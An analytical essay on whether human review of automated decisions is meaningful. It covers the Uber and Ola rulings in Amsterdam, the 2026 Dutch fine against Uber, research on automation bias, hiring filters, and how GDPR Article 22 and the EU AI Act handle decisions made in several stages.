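The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, sets a stricter test. EDPS (2025) defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. A signature alone cannot meet this test. It may be too demanding, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong with an accurate system does not improve its decisions. Regulators are still working out what they will accept. *Consultation Meaningful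 Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the ban on fabricated involvement but acknowledges that what makes intervention meaningful is not yet fully defined.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

Dutch courts have tested the guidance in cases involving a group of London drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the three cases on 4 April 2023. They are separate from the fine a regulator imposed on Uber in 2026.

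One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, that staff in a specialist risk team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two of them had to agree before an account was closed. The district court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

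The Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the drivers. Uber's procedure had not changed, but the judges wanted proof that its staff had influenced these decisions. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), Uber's own privacy statement counted against it because it said the company made automated decisions to deactivate users engaged in fraud. Its messages to the drivers also counted against it because they named no specific conduct. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, there were also no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had contacted between a block and a final decision.

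The court also mentioned that the risk team worked in Kraków. That seems a weak point, because someone in Poland can read a London driver's trip records as well as someone in London. It matters more that nobody spoke to the drivers. Repeatedly cancelling rides can be a sign of fraud, but a driver may have an innocent explanation that the trip records do not show.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber's message to him had described what he was accused of, and Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is better evidence than a second signature because it gives the reviewer information that the software lacked. But it is not conclusive, because a company could respond to this ruling by holding a five-minute call before every deactivation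 and ignoring what the driver says.

In the Ola case, the drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", among other things. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the district court held in 2021 that the score was profiling but did not lead to automated decisions under Article 22. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and also treated several other processes at the two companies as automated decisions, such as assigning rides and calculating prices.

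The drivers had gone to court largely to get explanations. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on all three judgments, reports that the companies had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the weight of each, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret. But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when a human takes the final decision and an algorithm played a crucial supporting role. He prefers the Austrian data protection authority's broader reading. The narrow reading also makes a convincing record of human involvement more valuable to a company, because such a record spares it the duty to explain.

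The drivers won their case but did not get their explanations at once. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply, which cost the company €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Whether reviewers notice errors

Green doubts the courts' assumption that a reviewer with enough time and authority would catch the system's mistakes. He collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them enacted or proposed laws, and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight they require. He also reviewed the experiments and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do so reliably. He argues that requiring oversight anyway gives governments false confidence to adopt faulty systems, and he wants agencies to prove that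 oversight works before they use an algorithm.

Some of that evidence came from Green's earlier work. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked 554 people recruited online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still made worse predictions than the algorithm alone. They also judged the score's accuracy poorly, and seeing it tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were members of the public who read a few lines about each defendant. A judge has more experience and can hear from lawyers, so the study is better evidence of how people weigh a score than of what happens in court.

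In a more recent study of hiring, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 participants to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases, yet a company could truthfully say that a person had made every selection.

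Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people in his research relied more on an assistant over time if it gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When it later gave wrong answers, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. His article does not give sample sizes or the size of the effect, so readers can learn little from it about how quickly this happens. But an office that tests its reviewers only in their first week could miss the problem.

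Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three Dutch studies with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. The studies compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert when other information contradicted it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second study, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them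 more alert.

These results offer limited reassurance, because a reviewer who defers to software only as much as to a respected colleague may still defer too much. They do suggest that the problem is not unique to machines, and that officials who have recently seen a system fail can behave differently from those who have not.

### When human review helps

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two when making decisions, but better when creating something. It also tended to do worse when the AI was better than the people, and better when it was not.

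Wilson and colleagues go too far in inferring that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, because the comparison is between the combination and whichever partner did better alone. Suppose officers alone decide 70% of cases correctly, software alone 90%, and the two together 85%. The combination is five points less accurate than the software, but applicants are still much better off than with the officers alone. If the officers are right in 90% of cases and the software in 80%, together they might reach 93%, since each catches some of the other's mistakes. The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. A reviewer who makes a few more mistakes overall may still prevent the worst ones, such as ending the benefits of someone who is seriously ill.

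In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff who answer calls about suspected neglect or abuse see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them of the fault and they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations.

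A later study of the same office, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), found a 20% gap between the rates at which the algorithm alone would have sent Black and white children's cases for investigation. After the workers' decisions, the gap was 9%. The smaller gap shows that the workers were not just confirming scores, though it doesn't prove that their individual decisions were right.

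The Allegheny staff had taken the call or read the notes of it, and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a high score did not fit an ordinary complaint. But Green and Chen's online participants saw much the same facts as the algorithm and had to guess whether it had weighed them properly, which software usually does better. The Allegheny workers also decided one family at a time. Cigna's doctors could have opened the patients' records, but they handled claims in batches by clicking a button, which gave them no reason to look.

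This explains why an extra signature added so little at Uber. Two employees looking at the same fraud flag have no more information than one, but an employee who phones the driver can find out something new. It also suggests that human review adds little when a decision depends entirely on facts the software already has, such as whether an applicant is over 65, unless someone suspects that those facts are wrong.

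### Training and explanations

When nominal review comes to light, organisations often promise to train their reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether errors in AI advice still mislead trained doctors. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included judging its output critically. Each worked through six patient cases with advice from ChatGPT, and for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors with correct advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

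A large effect remained after 20 hours of training, even though the participants had medical degrees and could have checked the advice against what they knew. Few benefits officers or recruiters get that much training. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the training helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Shorter preparation can help with a specific bias. In the hiring experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, which made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. It is unclear whether the effect would last through a month of screening, since participants took the test just before making their choices.

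Explanations do not always help reviewers catch a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see exactly how the model reached its figure were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who saw only the result, apparently because the detail overwhelmed them. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the EDPS also warns that an explanation may increase reliance on a system without helping the reviewer see that the system is unsuited to the case.

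Spatola cites a Stanford analysis in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people had a real incentive to check. A loan officer can test the explanation "refused because of two missed payments in March" by opening the March statement. A chart of 40 weighted factors gives her nothing to look up, so she may accept it because it looks thorough.

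Neither remedy changes the workload or the targets. In one of the EDPS's examples, summarised by Simmons & Simmons, advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications but often could not do so effectively because of poor training, excessive workloads, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. Training is the cheapest of these to fix, but if the employer leaves the caseload unchanged, reviewers may know exactly how to check a recommendation and still have only 72 seconds to do it.

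## Filtering before review and acting before review

Even a thorough human review comes too late if the organisation schedules it after software has removed most of the people concerned, or after the outcome has taken effect. For example, a recruiter may have ample time for every file she receives but no influence over applicants whose files the software screened out. Similarly, a reviewer who clears a driver of fraud cannot give him back the shifts he missed while his account was suspended.

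### Applicants the recruiter never sees

Suppose 10,000 people apply to an employer for 100 jobs. Software scores the applications and rejects 9,000 of them. A recruiter reads the other 1,000, rejects 900 and hires 100. The employer can truthfully say that a person decided on every hire, but a person decided only 900 of the 9,900 rejections, or about 9%.

An auditor who saw only the recruiter's override rate might overestimate her independence. If the employer treats every application that passes the filter as a recommendation to hire, she overrode 90% of recommendations by rejecting 900 of 1,000. All 900 overrides went against the applicant, and she could not rescue any of the 9,000 applicants the filter had rejected.

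The employer will also learn little about the filter's mistakes. Perhaps 2% of the 9,000, or 180 people, would have done the job well. One of them might have a two-year gap on her CV because she was caring for a parent, which a recruiter would have understood from the covering letter. The employer can compare the people it hired, but it never finds out how the 180 would have performed. If it later retrains the software on its successful employees, the training data will include none of the 180.

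Employers use filters to save time. At three minutes per application, reading all 10,000 would take 500 hours, while reading 1,000 takes 50. The difference is about eleven weeks of full-time work for one person. Some filtering does applicants no harm, such as removing duplicates or people without a licence that the job legally requires. It becomes a problem when the software estimates how well someone would suit the job, because the recruiter is supposed to make that judgement.

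### Five complications for decisions with several stages

Article 22 of the GDPR refers to "a decision", but an employer usually hires people in stages, some automated and some not. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) sets out five complications in applying Article 22 to such a process.

An organisation may involve people in most cases and automate the rest. For example, a housing association might have officers read 95% of applications while software refuses the 5% with gaps in their address history. The process as a whole has plenty of human input, but no officer reads the applications that the software refuses.

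It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. For example, a university's software might score applicants and sort them into three bands, and an admissions officer might then make offers within the top band. The officer made the decision if that means the offer, but if it means the sorting, software decided for everyone in the lower two bands.

It is also unclear whether an effect has to occur before it counts as significant. An insurer's software may check every claim, pay 98% at once and hold up the other 2% for months. The check could seriously harm any claimant but harms only that 2%. If only actual harm counts, the insurer cannot tell in advance which claimants are entitled to the article's safeguards.

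An automated step can rule out some outcomes before a person makes the final decision. An employment office's software might classify a job seeker as having poor prospects, and the adviser's screen would then offer no training courses for him. The adviser can talk to him at length and choose freely among the remaining options, but cannot send him on a course.

The last complication is that focusing on the final step can distract from the importance of earlier ones, including those that rule nothing out. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, calls this perhaps the most significant of the five. One of her examples is software that infers how much a customer is willing to pay. An insurance agent who sees such an estimate can still quote any premium, so a person makes the final decision and Article 22 may not apply, even if the estimate led the agent to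 raise the price.

Binns and Veale conclude that these problems will make it hard for courts and regulators to reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic situations. Later rulings suggest they were too pessimistic about some of the five. Selective automation now looks the easiest to resolve. Article 22 gives a right to each individual, so a court can ask whether a human took part in that person's case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in 2023, finding real human involvement in one Uber driver's deactivation but not in three others, although Uber described the same procedure for all four.

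*Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) discusses a program that finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. It argues that "decision" should include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for someone. It acknowledges the objection that "solely", in the article's phrase "based solely on automated processing", would then have no purpose, because the article would apply even if a human made the final choice. Six months later, the CJEU read "decision" broadly in SCHUFA, but it limited its ruling to scores on which the recipient "draws strongly". Software that merely contributes to a decision can therefore still fall outside the article.

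A hiring filter is a simpler case than a credit score because the 9,000 rejected applicants have no later stage. Software alone rejected them, whatever the recruiter does with the other 1,000. That does not always make the filter unlawful in the EU. The Working Party's guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated sifting to draw up a shortlist. Such an employer could rely on the contract exception, but would have to offer human review on request.

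The pessimistic prediction is more accurate for automated steps that influence an outcome without settling it. Lenders rely on scores to different degrees, and German courts disagreed for more than two years about how consumers could prove how strongly a lender had relied on one. A Future of Privacy Forum (2022) survey of European cases found that judging whether an effect is significant requires a "case-by-case analysis". Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since held that a person can demand an explanation only if an automated decision affected them. That rule is clear, but the insurer in the example still cannot tell beforehand which claimants will have a right to an explanation.

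A ranked list would be harder for courts to judge than a filter. Suppose a recruiter receives all 10,000 applications ranked by score, may open any of them, and stops after the first 200. Under the SCHUFA test, the result would depend on how strongly she relied on the ranking. A court might reasonably treat the applicant in 201st place, whom she nearly reached, differently from the one in 9,000th.

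Legislators could also create new gaps by limiting AI laws to data-driven systems. Hildebrandt warns that such laws would miss programs that apply fixed rules. An employer could use one of these programs to reject every applicant who has taken more than a year off work.

### How the UK regulator treats hiring stages

The ICO avoids much of this uncertainty by looking at each stage separately. In *Recruitment rewired*, the report on its talks with employers, the ICO expects an employer that relies on human involvement to apply that involvement consistently to all candidates within a stage. Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* explains that the ICO treats a tool as decision support only if a person decides whether each candidate goes on to the next stage. A tool that automatically rejects people because of a "fit" score makes automated decisions.

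On this approach, the filter that rejects 9,000 people is a separate stage, and the recruiter's work on the shortlist does not count as human involvement in it. Having her also read the 500 applications just below the cut-off would not solve the problem. She would probably rescue some good candidates, but the filter would still reject the other 8,500 people without human involvement.

The ICO's approach also covers recruiters who work from a ranked list. According to Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no*, a hiring manager who only shortlists the highest scorers is not meaningfully involved. The manager must review all the scores and have real influence over the result. Read literally, this still allows token review, because a manager could scroll through 10,000 scores in an hour. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions narrows this gap by expecting reviewers to weigh the data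 and other factors behind each decision.

More than 30 employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily, and the ICO says it did not audit or investigate them. They used automation most often to filter candidates early on, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. That may help explain why most of them believed, wrongly in the ICO's view, that their tools only supported decisions. An employer that thinks of hiring as one decision sees its managers interview and choose every new employee, and can miss that software turned other candidates away at the first stage.

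The employers that volunteered may not be typical. Employers that were uneasy about their tools had a reason not to volunteer, so the practice could be more common elsewhere. But the ICO was also interested in major employers, which receive more applications and have more reason to automate.

The ICO does not object to filters as such and accepts that they help employers process many applications quickly and consistently. Its research found that the public was generally comfortable with automated CV filtering but warier of online behavioural assessments. An employer can therefore either involve a person in every decision about a candidate or comply with the safeguards for automated decisions, which include human intervention on request.

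Reviewing rejections only on request usually takes much less time than reviewing them all. In the example, reading the 9,000 rejected applications at three minutes each would take 450 hours. If 3% of those applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the employer would spend 90 hours. Fewer requests would mean less work, so the employer has little reason to encourage them.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

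An organisation can also let an outcome take effect at once and leave any review until later. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions of this kind, which the company's software made about drivers between 2018 and 2022.

The public knows the Dutch authority's reasoning mainly from summaries, because neither the authority nor Uber had published the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared. The clearest summary is in *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which received the drivers' complaint in 2020 and worked with the Dutch authority on the case. The Dutch authority treated both temporary and permanent deactivations as automated decisions because no human took part in them. They had a significant effect because a blocked driver could not work through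 Uber.

The finding on temporary blocks matters most for other companies. The Working Party's guidelines mention a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign that an effect is significant, so a company might argue that a short suspension is not significant. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber said its fraud suspensions were usually brief, but the authority still counted them as significant. CNIL's summary mentions no minimum duration, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute block would also count. A sensible test would consider what the driver lost, since a two-hour block on a busy Friday night can cost more than one lasting a quiet weekday morning.

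The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said these decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). On that view, even a careful review by an employee after the block would have come too late to take the decision outside Article 22.

Uber disputes some of the facts. Sterling reports that Uber's systems flagged drivers for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or for accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Uber says it never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review. The authority says that software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, but Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The Next Web also reports that Uber told DutchNews it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts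 through automated systems alone. That seems inconsistent with Uber's claim that it never did so, but the wording may be the news site's paraphrase.

If Uber proves its point on appeal, the finding on permanent deactivations will be overturned. Uber would need a different argument for the temporary ones, such as that the suspensions were too short to have a significant effect.

The company also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total. It based the fine on Uber's turnover, and PPC Land calculates that the amount is about 1.85% of the company's 2025 revenue, against a legal maximum of 4%. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly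 about automated decisions, and the authority did not say how much was for each breach.

Courts may reduce or annul the fine, but the reasoning on temporary blocks could still stand. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge.

### Why few people ask for a review

The right to ask for a human review after software has acted, which companies often point to, protects only people who know that software decided their case, know that they can object, and think it worth the effort. PPC Land reports that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware of this right, according to a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026.

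Job applicants may not know that software rejected them, because the email can look exactly like one from a recruiter. The ICO told employers to improve how they inform candidates about automated decisions, which suggests that many people entitled to a review had no reason to request one.

Delay discourages people too. In the UK, an organisation normally has a month to respond. By then, the employer in the example may have filled all 100 posts, and an applicant whose challenge succeeds can hope at most for an invitation to apply again. A driver who earns €120 a day and works 22 days a month would lose €2,640 over that month.

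Few figures exist on how many people request a review or how many of those requests succeed. The UnitedHealth lawsuit alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed and that more than 90% of those appeals succeeded, but these figures concern insurance, not requests under data protection law. If rejected job applicants requested reviews at the same rate, an employer that had turned away 9,000 people would receive about 18 requests.

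Even much higher rates would leave most mistakes in place. If a platform wrongly blocks 1,000 drivers and three in five know about their right to a review, 600 could ask for one. If one in five of those does, the platform receives 120 requests, and if it grants 80% of them, 96 drivers get their accounts back through review. The platform can then report that reviewers side with drivers in 80% of cases, although review didn't help the other 904 drivers.

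When most requests for review succeed, a company should suspect that many similar mistakes remain among people who never asked. Those people's cases may be weaker on average, but the company can find out by having someone review a sample of them. Companies may interpret a small number of requests as a sign that people are satisfied, but that interpretation is more convincing when few of the requests succeed.

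The people who ask for a review are also unlikely to represent everyone else. A driver who speaks the company's language, keeps records of his trips and has savings can pursue a complaint for weeks. Another driver may switch to a competitor's app or find other work, in which case the company will never learn that it made a mistake.

### When software may act first

Some harms happen too fast for a person to review the case before the system acts. If a thief starts using a stolen bank card at three in the morning and the bank waits for an employee to arrive at nine, the thief has six hours to spend the money. Blocking the card immediately protects both the customer and the bank, and an employee can lift the block later if the payments were genuine. The GDPR's recitals name fraud prevention as a purpose for which national or EU law may authorise solely automated decisions.

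This argument could justify some of Uber's fraud suspensions, but not suspensions for low ratings. A driver's average rating falls over many trips, so an employee could look at the driver's record before the company acts, and a day's delay would rarely matter. A safety complaint, such as a passenger's report of an assault, may require an immediate block, but it does not depend on an average rating.

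Even where speed matters, the company may not need a full block. A platform that suspects a driver of taking detours can withhold the disputed part of the fare and let him keep working while someone checks the route, so that he risks losing a few euros instead of his income.

If only a full block will do, the company can limit the harm by having it expire after a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, unless an employee has looked at the case and confirmed the block. A backlog then can't keep innocent drivers off the road past that time, because the company has to either provide enough reviewers or let the drivers return. The software must not be able to renew the block by itself, since a series of short blocks can do as much damage as a long one.

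The review should also start without the affected person having to request it. Suppose a platform's software blocks 100 drivers for suspected fraud, of whom 80 are guilty and 20 are innocent. If each guilty driver would otherwise steal €50 a day, the blocks prevent €4,000 of fraud a day. If each innocent driver earns €120 in a ten-hour day, the blocks cost those 20 people €2,400 a day. The blocks do more good than harm overall, but the innocent drivers bear a cost that the company and its passengers do not share. An innocent driver loses €48 if a reviewer clears him after four working hours, and €360 if the review takes three days.

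Compensation would give the company a reason to hurry. Reviewing all 100 cases at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours, which costs €1,000 if a reviewer costs €40 an hour. Paying the 20 innocent drivers for their lost earnings would cost €960 after four hours and €7,200 after three days. The company would save €6,240 by finishing the reviews in four hours instead of three days, which is far more than the reviews cost. If it owes the drivers nothing, it has much less reason to staff the review team at weekends.

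But compensation could distort the reviews. If the company pays only when it clears a driver, its reviewers are under pressure to confirm the suspicion, much as Medicare's contractors earn money only from refusals that stand. The reviewer also sees an account that the software has already blocked, and may worry that she will be blamed if she reopens it and the driver turns out to be a fraudster. One solution is to pay drivers for every hour beyond a deadline, whatever the reviewer concludes. Some guilty drivers would then receive small sums, but the company would save money by reviewing faster rather than by reaching a particular conclusion.

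These limits alone do not make an automated block lawful. In the EU, a company still needs one of Article 22's exceptions if the block has a significant effect. It would struggle to argue that immediate blocks are necessary to perform its contract with the driver if an employee could check the case within minutes. A law that authorises blocks against fraud would be a more secure basis, and it could include the time limit, the automatic review and the compensation as safeguards. The UK mostly allows automated blocks if the company provides the statutory safeguards, which require human intervention only when someone asks for it.

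The EU has a stricter rule for people who work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must answer a request for review within two weeks. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer compensation if correction is no longer possible. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A large platform can probably comply by keeping reviewers on duty around the clock. A small one may find this expensive, and will have more reason to withhold a suspicious payment instead of blocking the account.

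Any compensation for the drivers in the Uber case will come late. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for damages. The most recent deactivations in the case date from 2022, so even a driver who lost his income then has waited about four years.

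## Splitting one decision into parts that each escape the rule

Many oversight rules apply only to decisions or systems above a certain level of importance, so an organisation can avoid them by dividing an important decision into parts that look minor. It can split the work by function, for instance by using separate software modules to extract facts from a CV, rank candidates and recommend whom to interview. It can split by size, replacing one large measure with many small ones, such as minor cuts to a worker's hours. It can also split responsibility by having several people each approve part of a case, so that nobody judges the whole.

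Organisations often have good reasons to divide a decision. Developers can test and replace separate modules more easily, employers adjust hours because demand changes, and a second signature makes fraud harder. Division bypasses oversight when the parts together determine how an organisation treats someone, but no reviewer has to consider them together.

### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

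Splitting by function matters most under the EU's AI Act, because its oversight duties apply to one AI system at a time. A system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in the act's Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts such a system if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already completed;
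- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The act's high-risk duties do not apply to an exempt system, so its provider does not have to design it for human oversight, and the organisations that use it do not have to assign a trained person to supervise it.

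According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and a provider cannot change it just by requiring human involvement. A reviewer's signature might take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not change the system's classification, which gives providers more reason to redraw the system's boundaries.

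The European Commission published the draft, which is not binding, on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

The Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly. Software performs a narrow procedural task if it sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for, marks duplicate documents in a visa file or flags incomplete forms. It goes beyond such a task if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful" or scores them, because these outputs are likely to affect the assessment.

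A preparatory task comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. In the Commission's example, a program gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the claimant's case. Recommending an outcome for that claimant is not a preparatory task, even if the officer makes the final decision.

The other two exemptions concern work a person has already finished. A program may flag contradictions in an official's completed report, but may not substitute a materially different result. It may also compare completed decisions with earlier ones and point out discrepancies, as long as someone then properly reviews both the discrepancy and what the first official took into account.

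The exemptions do not apply to a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement about them. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who did the interviews. The software loses its exemption because it profiles the recruiters, even though it does not evaluate the applicants.

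### Who checks an exemption

The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. Before putting the system on the market or into service, it must document its reasons, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. An authority can request this documentation, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

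The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate law from the proposal to rewrite Article 22, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the four conditions and the exception for profiling unchanged and kept the duties to document and register, but it shortened the register entry. A provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to include a short summary of its grounds or list the countries where it offers the system.

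A rejected applicant who knows the name of the software can find out from the register that its provider considers it "preparatory", but not why. This makes splitting harder for outsiders to detect, because a provider can describe one module accurately and leave out what the next module does with its output. The register would be more useful if each entry also named the kinds of system that normally receive the software's output.

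### One hiring process built in two ways

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and wants to interview 50 people. It first buys a single program that reads the CVs, checks the candidates' professional licences, scores how well each person matches the job and books interviews with the top 50. This program is high-risk. The Commission classifies matching and ranking tools this way even if recruiters can override them, because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. The program also profiles the candidates, so none of the exemptions apply.

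The employer then replaces the program with four modules. An extraction module turns the CVs into a searchable database. A verification module checks each licence number against an official register. A matching module calculates how closely each record fits the job description. A scheduling module offers interviews to the closest matches first until it has filled all 50 slots, and the same 50 people get interviews as before.

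Judged separately, the extraction, verification and scheduling modules resemble systems that the Commission lists as exempt. The matching module should count as high-risk even on its own, because the Commission treats assessing a candidate's compatibility with a job description as high-risk. Its supplier might still call it preparatory because it only compares two texts, but that should not exempt it. Splitting the process could therefore leave the matching module as the only part subject to the act's oversight duties.

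This would matter if the extraction module made mistakes. If it misread 2% of the CVs, for example by omitting foreign qualifications, 40 candidates would receive scores based on incomplete records. Someone supervising only the matching module would see it score those records correctly. The scheduling module also excludes people without anyone recording a rejection, since the candidate in 51st place never receives an invitation.

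In its draft, the Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A module that would be exempt on its own then loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked steps. All four of the employer's modules would probably be high-risk on this reading.

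The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission makes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A scheduler that finds times for 50 people a recruiter has already chosen would qualify, but the employer's scheduler should not, because it chooses the people itself using the match scores.

The classification is less certain if the employer drops the matching module and instead has a recruiter search the database for candidates with a degree and five years' experience. The Commission treats a searchable CV database as exempt, but it treats a sourcing tool as high-risk when recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and the tool produces a shortlist of matching profiles. A database search that returns 50 names does much the same thing. The sourcing tool in the Commission's example also searches social media and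 job boards, but the Commission does not say that this is why the tool is high-risk.

Article 6(3) does not mention split systems, so a court could reject the Commission's reading. But the court would have good reason to accept it, because the exemptions are for systems that do not materially influence the outcome, and the employer's modules together determine who gets an interview.

A court applying Article 22 of the GDPR could treat the scheduling module's failure to invite the 51st candidate as a decision in its own right. Binns and Veale showed how hard it can be to locate "the decision" in a process with several stages. Davis and Schwemer point out that nothing in the wording of Article 22 limits it to the final decision, so software may already have made one decision before a person makes the next. Treating each stage as a separate decision works less well if five modules each slightly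 reduce a candidate's chances and none settles the outcome. Someone then has to consider their effects together.

### Ten small cuts to a worker's hours

Effects can also add up when the same system makes a series of small decisions. Suppose scheduling software offers a shop worker 40 hours a week at €15 an hour and then cuts her offered hours by 3% every month. The first cut removes 1.2 hours, or €18, a week. A manager would probably not think this needed a review.

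Each cut takes 3% of the hours that remain, so after *n* cuts the worker has 40 × 0.97ⁿ hours. After ten cuts, her week has fallen from 40 hours to about 29.5, a loss of 26%, and she earns about €158 less a week. No cut was larger than the first, and the tenth removed only about 55 minutes.

If the software had removed all 10.5 hours at once, the worker could have made a strong case that the decision significantly affected her under Article 22. National Law Review lists allocating or withdrawing shifts among the automated processes that businesses may need to check against that article. But a complaint about the tenth cut alone would concern less than an hour a week.

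The AI Act leaves room for a similar argument. Its high-risk uses include systems for decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship. The Commission interprets "decision" to include omissions, so a failure to offer hours could count, and it gives a significant change to regular working hours as an example. But under its interpretation, a decision must also reach a "threshold of significance", which excludes everyday adjustments such as the timing of lunch within a shift. The Commission's explanation of that threshold does not specify a period over which to measure the change. An employer could therefore call each 3% cut an everyday adjustment. If the contract guarantees no hours, the employer could add that even the full loss did not alter the worker's contractual rights.

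The AI Act classifies allocating tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits as a separate high-risk use. If the software offers the worker fewer shifts because she responds slowly to messages, it may fall into that category, however small each cut is. Software that relies only on the hours workers say they are available generally would not.

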